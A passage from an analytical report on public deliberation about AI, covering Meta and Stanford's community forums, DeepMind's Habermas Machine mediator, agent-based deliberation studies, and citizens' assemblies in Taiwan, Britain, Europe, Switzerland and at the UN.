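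Even a perfect control group would show only the effect of the whole weekend, without separating the effect of the discussions from that of the briefings or the experts. Meta says it develops the educational materials with Stanford and other outside experts. Meta also chose the four countries and the subject, how chatbots should behave. Nobody asked participants about the company's larger decisions, such as whether to release its model weights or build more powerful systems.

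Meta says that forum results inform its products and policies. In its March 2026 account of the series, Meta names only one specific change, a speech-detection tool for its virtual worlds called "mute assist", which came out of an earlier forum on harassment in the metaverse. It names none from the forums on AI.

### Later forums

In October 2024 Meta and Stanford held a forum on AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) reports nearly 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and 1,033 controls. Participants considered how proactive and how humanlike an agent should be, and when it should ask for consent.

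A year later Cohere, DoorDash, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal joined Meta for an industry-wide forum with 503 people in the United States and India. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, participants liked the idea of agents doing repetitive, low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to risky uses if the agent needed the user's final approval. They also wanted agents to ask about cultural preferences instead of guessing them from location or language.

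These views are sensible and require little of the companies. In Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, says that the views "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", which suggests that Cohere already agreed with them. Neither Stanford's announcement nor Meta's summary names a product that any of the six changed. Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, said that more companies would join another forum in 2026.

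Meta held a separate forum on AI glasses in November 2025, and Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) published the American results in June. Among 319 participants, opposition to glasses that automatically determine when to record rose from 54.7% to 72.7%. Support for having no rules on the use of AI glasses in public fell from 35.8% to 24.3%. After deliberating, only 23.9% wanted companies to decide how people use the glasses in public.

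Some of the other shifts are smaller than they look. Support for letting governments set the rules in public places rose from 31.6% to 38.9%, but the share with no opinion fell by about as much and the average rating barely moved (4.05 to 4.25), so the rise came mostly from fewer people answering "don't know". The control group took both surveys, but the report compares them with participants only on their answers before the event, so the report cannot show how much of any change came from deliberating.

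The forums also suggest that public opinion on AI changes quickly. In October 2023, 49.8% of the American participants thought, before deliberating, that AI had a positive impact on their lives, compared with 38.2% of a new sample in November 2025. That drop is larger than the change within either forum, where deliberation moved participants in AI's favour by 4.6 and 9 points. A company that relied on the 2023 results today would be using outdated opinions.

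### A deliberation on Colorado's AI law

In October 2025, Stanford also held a deliberative poll on the proposals in Colorado's AI Act, which regulates algorithms that help make decisions about people rather than chatbots. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes topics that included AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, and how to divide legal responsibility between the firms that develop a system and those that use it. These questions are more consequential than how often a chatbot should identify itself, because the answers create rights that a person refused a job or a flat could use.

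The poll had a national sample of 202 participants and 273 controls, and a Colorado sample of 52 participants and 67 controls. The Colorado sample is too small to show much. If about half of each group supported a proposal, the gap between participants and controls after the event would have to be about 18 percentage points to be statistically significant, compared with about 9 points in the national sample. Comparing each person's answers before and after the event would help, but a modest effect among Coloradans would still be easy to miss.

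The legislature had passed the law in 2024 and later delayed enforcement until June 30, 2026, as Government Technology reported. In March 2026, StateScoop reported that a state working group had unanimously agreed on proposals to guide amendments, after months of tension between consumer advocates and the technology industry. The proposals covered disclosure and who is responsible when something goes wrong, which overlaps heavily with what the citizens had discussed five months earlier, but a deliberative poll can shape a law only if a legislator or negotiator chooses to use it.

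### An AI mediator

Forums like these take a lot of organising, and only a few people can talk in each group. Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to get round this with the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that drafts a group's common statement from its members' opinions. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who held that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it on 5,734 people in Britain in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

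A group of about five people gets a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each member writes a short opinion in private. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The system then simulates an election using the predicted rankings, with a voting rule that stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. Participants rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner, and the system repeats these steps to produce a revised statement. The whole round takes about 15 minutes.

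To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each as mediator. The mediators had some training and could earn a generous bonus if the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. This is a modest advantage over amateurs, and a professional mediator might well have done better. But the machine took seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes.

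The machine also left groups less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured this as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of an issue, so a group of five that splits three to two scores 20 points and one that splits four to one scores 60. Groups scored about eight points higher on average after using the machine. One person joining the majority raises a group's score by 40 points, so the average change is equivalent to roughly one extra person doing so in one of every five groups.

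A further experiment tested whether people would have converged without mediation, just by seeing what others thought. Its 372 participants read and rated one another's opinions but saw no group statement, and their level of agreement did not change. This is a better comparison than Meta's forums offer, because both groups spent their time on the same kind of task. But the participants who read opinions never talked to each other, so the result does not show that the machine works better than an ordinary conversation. Convergence was similar in rounds where the human mediator's statement had won, so a good shared statement seems to help regardless of who writes it.

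The team then tried the machine on a representative sample of 200 people, in what they called a virtual citizens' assembly. It met online for three one-hour sessions and had no expert testimony, so participants had much less time and information than in a real assembly. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for easier entry for asylum seekers from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change.

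Two years later, several of the same researchers assessed the machine's limits in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). The paper starts from Fishkin's "trilemma", the difficulty of having mass participation, equal voices and careful discussion all at once. An AI mediator could in principle read thousands of opinions, but the experiments used groups of no more than five. The machine does not collect the opinions or manage a live conversation, and the 2024 version could not check facts, so a badly informed group may get a well-written statement that repeats its mistakes.

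The mediator's fairness is harder to settle. The first drafts gave minority opinions a weight of 29%, which matched the minority's average share of the group, but the weight rose to 36% after the round of criticism. Some people would call that a bias and others a safeguard against majority rule. Tessler and colleagues point out that designers can adjust the voting rule to give minorities more weight. The weighting is therefore a political choice, and participants may not know that anyone has made it. The researchers also accept that a language model's opacity can undermine the legitimacy of its output, and they recommend tools that continuously check whether the mediator is fair.

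### Agents that deliberate for people

A person using the Habermas Machine still has to write an opinion and respond to drafts. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had AI agents deliberate instead. In one experiment, 746 Americans helped divide a budget among four priorities on an AI safety topic. For privacy, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and personal ownership of data.

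Each participant went through three procedures in random order. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed them and then argued on their behalf against other agents. In the third, a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the budget by itself. On a ten-point scale, participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 for taking part themselves, 6.9 for being represented by an agent and 6.1 for the single model.

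Anthis and colleagues report that representation by an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and taking part directly, as measured by one questionnaire. Agents closed just over half of the gap on the ten-point scale and about 40% on the ratings people gave during the process. Agents did better on perceived fairness, where their scores were not significantly different from those for taking part directly. Taking part directly also meant talking to four machines. When the researchers asked participants to compare agents with a discussion among humans, opinion split evenly, but nobody in the study had tried a human discussion.

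The more worrying result comes from 5,947 discussions in which agents represented simulated people. An agent had more influence on the final budget if its instructions were to write longer messages, cooperate less or ask for specific numbers. Speaking later also increased its influence. Agents built on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those built on Mistral Large the least. Telling an agent to argue with structured logic instead of personal stories made no significant difference.

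Participants noticed some of this. One complained that "my agent was steamrolled", and people with less cooperative agents were happier with being represented. If this system made real decisions, users would soon learn to tell their agents to be stubborn and long-winded, and those who could afford the best model might also have an advantage. Anthis and colleagues suggest speaking budgets, which would limit how often each agent can talk, but have not tested them.

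### Are satisfaction and agreement evidence of a good decision?

Most of these studies measure whether participants enjoyed the process or whether their views converged, neither of which shows that the group decided well. Both are still worth knowing, because an assembly that people hated would not last long, and a group that cannot agree on anything gives a government little to act on.

Agreement can come easily when nobody has to make trade-offs. Anthis and colleagues first ran 1,000 discussions in which agents wrote open-ended policies on AI swarms. The simulated people were readily satisfied, and every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. Disagreement appeared only in the later budget discussions, when money for one priority had to come out of another. The 2024 Habermas Machine paper notes that people may endorse a group statement because it reflects a fair process, without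 fully sharing the view it expresses. Someone can accept "we value both safety and innovation" as a good account of the discussion and still oppose whatever law follows from it.

Participants' satisfaction is even weaker evidence. In the forum on AI glasses, 87% of the American participants rated the event as valuable. The share who knew what an AI "hallucination" is rose from 38.4% to 55%, but only 13.4% could say afterwards what kind of data language models use, up from 12%. This gap in knowledge matters little for deciding whether glasses should record strangers, which depends mostly on values, but it would matter much more for judging how dangerous a new model is.

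Ratings of fairness are relevant to legitimacy because people will often accept a decision they dislike if they think the procedure was fair. But in these studies the ratings come from participants, who usually had nothing at stake, whereas a real decision would bind millions of people who did not take part. Researchers would learn more by asking non-participants whether they accept the outcome, especially those who would lose by it. They could also give two similar groups briefings written by different people and see whether the groups reach the same conclusion. DeepMind's virtual assembly came closest to this kind of check. Separate groups tended to move in the same direction on five of its nine questions, but they all had the same mediator.

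## Citizens' panels run outside the companies

Governments, universities and charities have also convened panels on AI. A government can turn a panel's advice into law. Advocates most often cite Taiwan, where an anti-fraud law took effect four months after a citizens' deliberation on AI.

### Taiwan's deliberations in 2023 and 2024

In May 2023 Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, then led by Audrey Tang, joined the Collective Intelligence Project's programme of "alignment assemblies". The ministry's *Alignment Assemblies* describes their aim as keeping AI consistent with people's interests. The ministry began with a vote on Polis, in which 403 people cast 8,591 votes. National Chengchi University then ran workshops in Taipei and Tainan for 95 people.

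According to Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops*, most participants were volunteers who had contributed to the ministry's Ideathon, an ideas competition, and the rest were invited experts. The workshops therefore differed from the usual citizens' assembly, whose members are drawn by lot. More than 60% of participants worked in digital technology or design. In the Polis vote, 95% agreed that AI-generated content should label its sources, and 92% wanted public servants to be trained before they used AI at work. Participants asked for regular public hearings, ways to trace AI-generated content and better public education. The organisers planned to use one of the discussion topics in the submission rules for the next Ideathon, but said they could not guarantee any wider effect on policy, which depended on the civil service.

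The ministry's second attempt was much closer to a citizens' assembly. It sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and received 1,760 valid replies. On 23 March 2024, 447 people met online for an afternoon in 44 groups, using Stanford's method of deliberative polling. The question was how large platforms should use AI to protect "information integrity", which roughly means whether people can trust what they see online. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens' Deliberative Assembly* gives the results, including these:

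| Proposal | Support afterwards | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should use new technology to detect AI-generated content | 89% | +2.6 |
| Government should heavily fine platforms whose misuse of AI harms information integrity | 85.5% | −4.4 |
| Government should suspend AI systems that break the standards until someone has reviewed and corrected them | 83.5% | −6.9 |
| An independent, representative civic group should oversee fact-checking | 79.4% | −4.3 |
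| Platforms should have to disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 55.6% | −27.5 |

Support for most proposals fell, though usually from a very high level. The steep drop on disclosing algorithms suggests that participants heard an objection that had not occurred to them, although the ministry reports no control group to confirm this. The assembly never really answered its first question, whether platforms should regulate themselves or the government should supervise them. Afterwards, 85.3% agreed that platforms should bear primary responsibility and 86.2% agreed that the government should, so at least 71% agreed with both.

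The participants were also unusually well educated and familiar with computers. About 88% had been to college, and 92.7% needed a computer or the internet for work, against the organisers' target of 53.6%. The ministry weighted the results by age, gender and region, which does not correct for either difference. The shortage of people who rarely use computers is a serious problem in a discussion of online deception, since they may be among the easiest to deceive.

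### Did the assembly produce the anti-fraud law?

Tang (2025), in *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down*, recalls seeing an AI-generated scam video on Facebook in March 2024, in which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared to offer investment advice in Mandarin. It was one of many such scams. In a later speech, Tang said that a citizens' assembly supported making platforms jointly liable, verifying advertisers' identities, and slowing connections to foreign platforms that broke the rules. More than 85% of the members were happy with the package and the others could live with it, and Tang said elsewhere that it became law as a result.

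The law, the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, came into force on 31 July 2024, according to Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan*. Large platforms must make advertisers use their real names, remove fraudulent advertisements within a set time and publish transparency reports. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that Meta had to pay NT$16 million (about US$533,000) in fines under the act that year for failing to disclose who had sponsored advertisements on Facebook.

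But the government had decided to legislate before the assembly met. Two days earlier, an official said that the interior ministry was drafting a special anti-fraud law and would submit it in late April (Taipei Times, 2024). Some of the duties were already in force by October 2023, when platforms had to take down suspected fraudulent investment advertisements within 24 hours of a police notice or pay NT$120,000 each time (Taipei Times, 2023). Draft amendments to the investment law also included a real-name rule for such advertisements, according to the law firm Lee and Li.

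The ministry's results do not fully match Tang's account either. They include no survey question about slower connections, the identity of advertisers or liability for scam advertisements, and the figures of around 85% are for separate proposals, not for a package. The groups may still have discussed these ideas, since one of the ten main concerns in the ministry's summary was how to make foreign companies pay fines.

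The ministry followed up quickly, meeting large technology companies on 17 April. The companies responded positively to the idea of submitting their language models to the ministry's AI evaluation centre. In its report, the ministry claims less than Tang does, saying only that the opinions it collected "correspond to" the cabinet's draft law. The opinions and the draft match best on deepfakes, since the draft required advertisers to disclose them and more than 88% of the assembly wanted labels on AI-generated content.

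So the assembly probably made it easier to stand up to the platforms, and may have shaped some details, but it did not cause Taiwan to write an anti-fraud law. Comparing the interior ministry's draft from before 23 March with the bill the cabinet approved in May would show how much the citizens changed. Until someone does that, the assembly deserves only part of the credit for what followed, including the fall of more than 94% in deepfake investment scams that Tang reports for 2025. Tang also includes an amendment to the Electronic Signatures Act in the story, but that link looks even weaker. Fan's *The Third Reading of the Draft Amendment to the Electronic Signatures Act* describes the change as bringing a law more than 20 years old into line with international standards.

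### Plurality and its critics

Tang and the economist Glen Weyl call the thinking behind these exercises Plurality and set it out in a 2024 book of that name. They want digital tools to help people cooperate across social divisions without erasing their differences. Polis and Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, are two such tools. Community Notes shows a correction under a post only if people who usually disagree with each other agree that the correction is helpful.

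A third tool, quadratic voting, measures how strongly people feel. Each voter gets a budget of credits, and casting *n* votes on an issue uses *n*² credits. Someone with 100 credits can cast ten votes on a single issue, or five on each of four issues. A minority that cares a great deal can therefore outvote a majority that barely cares, but only by giving up influence on other issues.

A serious criticism is that looking for agreement can hide real conflicts of interest. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe made this argument against consensus politics long before Plurality existed. At Taiwan's 2023 workshops, for example, one of the main concerns was whether workers or employers would benefit from the labour AI saves. A tool that rewards statements both sides accept will favour "AI should benefit everyone" over any particular division of the money, and employers can accept that statement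 much more easily than most particular divisions.

Defenders can reply that a government may act on the common ground at once and leave the rest to elections and unions. That is fair as long as nobody mistakes the common ground for everything that matters. Online fraud was also a much easier test for Plurality than a dispute over who pays for automation would be, because hardly anyone in Taiwan wanted more deepfake scams.

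### Britain's People's Panel

In November 2023 Britain hosted governments and AI companies at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit. Connected by Data, a British organisation that campaigns for a public say over data and AI, convened a People's Panel on AI the same week. Its 11 members, chosen to reflect a range of backgrounds, attended the AI Fringe instead of the summit. The Fringe was a separate programme of talks, mostly in London, where they could hear and question experts.

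The panel wanted a global body for AI governance that included citizens, a British system that put citizens at the centre of decisions, and training for people whose work would change. With only 11 members, it could not show what the country thought, but it gave better evidence that people with no background in AI could follow the debate and reach sensible conclusions in a few days.

The panel had almost no influence on the summit. The governments published their joint declaration on the first day, before the panel had finished, and the British government does not appear to have replied to the panel's recommendations. The panel mattered more to its organisers. Connected by Data's *Tim weeknotes* (2026) lists it among the projects that led to a later campaign at the United Nations.

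### Two European panels

The European Commission's 2023 panel on virtual worlds shows how much timing can help. About 150 randomly chosen Europeans met over three weekends that spring and made 23 recommendations. The Commission drew on the panel's work in the virtual worlds strategy it published in July, including values such as freedom of choice and transparency. The strategy was a policy paper, not a law, and values like these rarely meet much resistance. But the panel's advice was easy to use because the Commission had asked for it just before writing the strategy.

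Belgium's panel on AI, held in early 2024 while the country chaired the EU's Council of ministers, had no such document. *How Belgium is Giving Citizens a Say on AI* (Wetherall-Grujić, 2024) reports that the organisers invited 16,200 people and more than 1,000 registered interest. They chose 60 to match the Belgian population, except that a third were aged 16 to 24. The members set their own agenda, which covered the environment, defence and security, health, Europe's place in the world, work and education, and democracy and the media.

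The European Parliament held its final debate on the AI Act before the panel's third weekend. The panel was never meant to influence that law, and the organisers planned to present its conclusions to policymakers in May. Maarten Demarsin, one of the organisers, said it would be "an amazing success" if the findings fed into the EU's strategic agenda on AI, or if a later presidency held its own assembly. Both could happen without anyone adopting any of the panel's recommendations, and there is little sign so far that either has.

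Wetherall-Grujić calls this the first time an EU institution had launched a consultation on AI, but the Commission had run an open online consultation on its AI white paper in 2020. The new part was choosing people by lot. Jonathan Moskovic, who sat on the panel's oversight committee, argues that "nothing is too complex for citizens to have a say on" if they get enough time. The controlled studies give some support to this argument where a question depends mostly on values. The argument is less convincing for technical questions, and Belgium's panel did not test it, because giving broad advice about six areas of life is much less demanding than deciding how to regulate one dangerous system.

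Critics worry that assemblies take power from elected politicians. Advocates answer that panels only advise, which is true in Belgium's case, but this answer weakens their claim that panels give citizens a real share in decisions. The European Commission still uses the method. In November 2026, its *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience* announced the end of another panel, though not one on AI.

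### Switzerland, Scotland and Snohomish County

EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) is the fullest account of any of these panels. The centre, at a technical university in Lausanne in French-speaking Switzerland, ran the assembly with the University of Geneva in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people. Of these, 734 answered a survey and 177 were willing and able to attend for four days. The organisers drew 40 by weighted lottery. They corrected for the volunteers' high level of education, but people on the political right remained slightly underrepresented.

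The members chose five issues and wrote 20 proposals. They asked for a federal office for AI, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and an independent body to audit ethical compliance. They also wanted a label for work made by humans, a right for authors to refuse to let AI use their work, and more money for sports clubs, scouts and theatres so that people would keep meeting in person.

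Members also proposed lasting public funding for AI research, and their examples included EPFL and Apertus, a Swiss language model that EPFL helped to build. The association Demoscan designed and facilitated the sessions, but EPFL hosted them, and one of its professors, Marcel Salathé, gave the introductory lecture and spoke again the next day. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and they may well have wanted the funding without EPFL's involvement. Still, an organiser that could benefit from the recommendations should leave more of the teaching to others.

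The organisers promised to publicise the proposals and explore how to bring them into later debates. Their report contains no response from the Swiss government and no commitment from anyone to respond.

The University of Edinburgh brought together 99 people for one day in spring 2026, in what it calls a "stakeholder assembly". They came from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. The university's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* does not mention choosing participants by lottery, so the event is weak evidence of what ordinary Scots would decide. Participants wanted any company that used Scottish health data to be legally required to show a public benefit. They also proposed that new commercial data centres set up trusts to share gains with nearby communities, and that the British government create a permanent citizens'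 assembly on AI. The university's June announcement includes no reply from the Scottish or British government.

Snohomish County, Washington, held a panel of 40 residents who approved 35 recommendations in 2026. A county can fairly quickly change how its own offices buy and use AI, but it has no authority over how a company trains a frontier model.

Several demands recur across these panels. Participants in Taiwan and Switzerland wanted to know whether a human or a machine had made something. The British, Swiss and Scottish groups all wanted training and a continuing role for citizens in decisions about AI.

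None of the recommendations described here would set a pace for frontier AI. Taiwan's assembly came nearest when it supported suspending systems that break information standards, but that would stop particular harmful products rather than slow development. TIME's *Audrey Tang* reports that Taiwan had used online forums a year earlier to ask people whether governments should slow AI development, though the ministry's table of the statements with the most agreement includes none about pace.

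The Swiss case is the most revealing because the members could choose their own issues. In the survey beforehand, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. The assembly's preamble says that AI may be developing too rapidly "for the pace of politics", and calls for limits on the decisions AI systems can make by themselves. The members asked politicians to move faster but did not ask AI companies to slow down. They may not have wanted a slowdown, or they may have kept to measures Switzerland could take alone. The global assembly on pace that Landemore and Tang propose would at least ask people directly about a slowdown, but these panels give little idea of how they would answer.

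### A citizens' track at the United Nations

In September 2024 Connected by Data published five designs for global deliberation on AI, listed in The Living Library's *Global citizen deliberation on artificial intelligence*. Citizens could review the results of AI summits and scientific reports, or an independent global assembly could meet. Organisers could also hold linked dialogues in many countries, collect views with digital tools, or add AI to the agenda of assemblies on other subjects. The last option would be the cheapest, and the global assembly would probably be the hardest to fund. Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2025–26* reports only that the organisation helped the Iswe Foundation with a fundraising plan for a global assembly.

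The current campaign instead starts from the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026 with delegations from 163 countries. Campaigners want a "citizens' track", modelled on a similar one at the COP30 climate conference, to feed public views into the Dialogue. Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026) describes the campaign's opening meeting in March, which more than 50 people attended and which the Swiss foreign ministry's democracy section helped to hold.

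The campaign mainly asks for "docking points", the term Davies uses in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* for places in the official process where leaders must hear and consider the results of public deliberation. It also hopes to support hundreds of community assemblies before the next Dialogue and the 2027 AI summit in Geneva.

Some of these events would be much shorter and more open than a citizens' assembly. *Trialing a Community Conversation on AI for the Citizens' Track* (Davies, 2026) outlines a format that lasts one and a half to three hours and is open to anyone who turns up. This would let far more people take part, including in places that cannot afford a lottery and four days of experts. But people who come to an open meeting about AI are likely to have strong views on it already, and combining the results of hundreds of such meetings would not make the participants representative.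 Reports to the UN should keep the results of open meetings separate from those of assemblies chosen by lot.

So far the campaign has gained access to events around the Dialogue, but no formal place in it. It answered the co-chairs' open call for written comments, launched its white paper at the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters, and held a workshop there on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue closed. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) describes the docking points discussed at the workshop as proposals. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists governments, companies, civil society, academics and the technical community as participants in the yearly meeting, but mentions no citizens' track. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, a short account of the official summary, doesn't mention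 one either.

The next stage also had no dedicated budget at the end of July, and the permanent unit that would run it was still only a rough plan. Connected by Data was the interim secretariat, and the campaign's website, Citizens' Track on AI, advertised September workshops to design a toolkit for local organisers.

The next Dialogue takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its two co-chairs, one from Saint Kitts and Nevis and one from South Korea, took up their posts in October 2026. Without a new treaty or much money, they could create a modest link between the assemblies and the Dialogue by promising to publish a written reply to whatever the assemblies send them.
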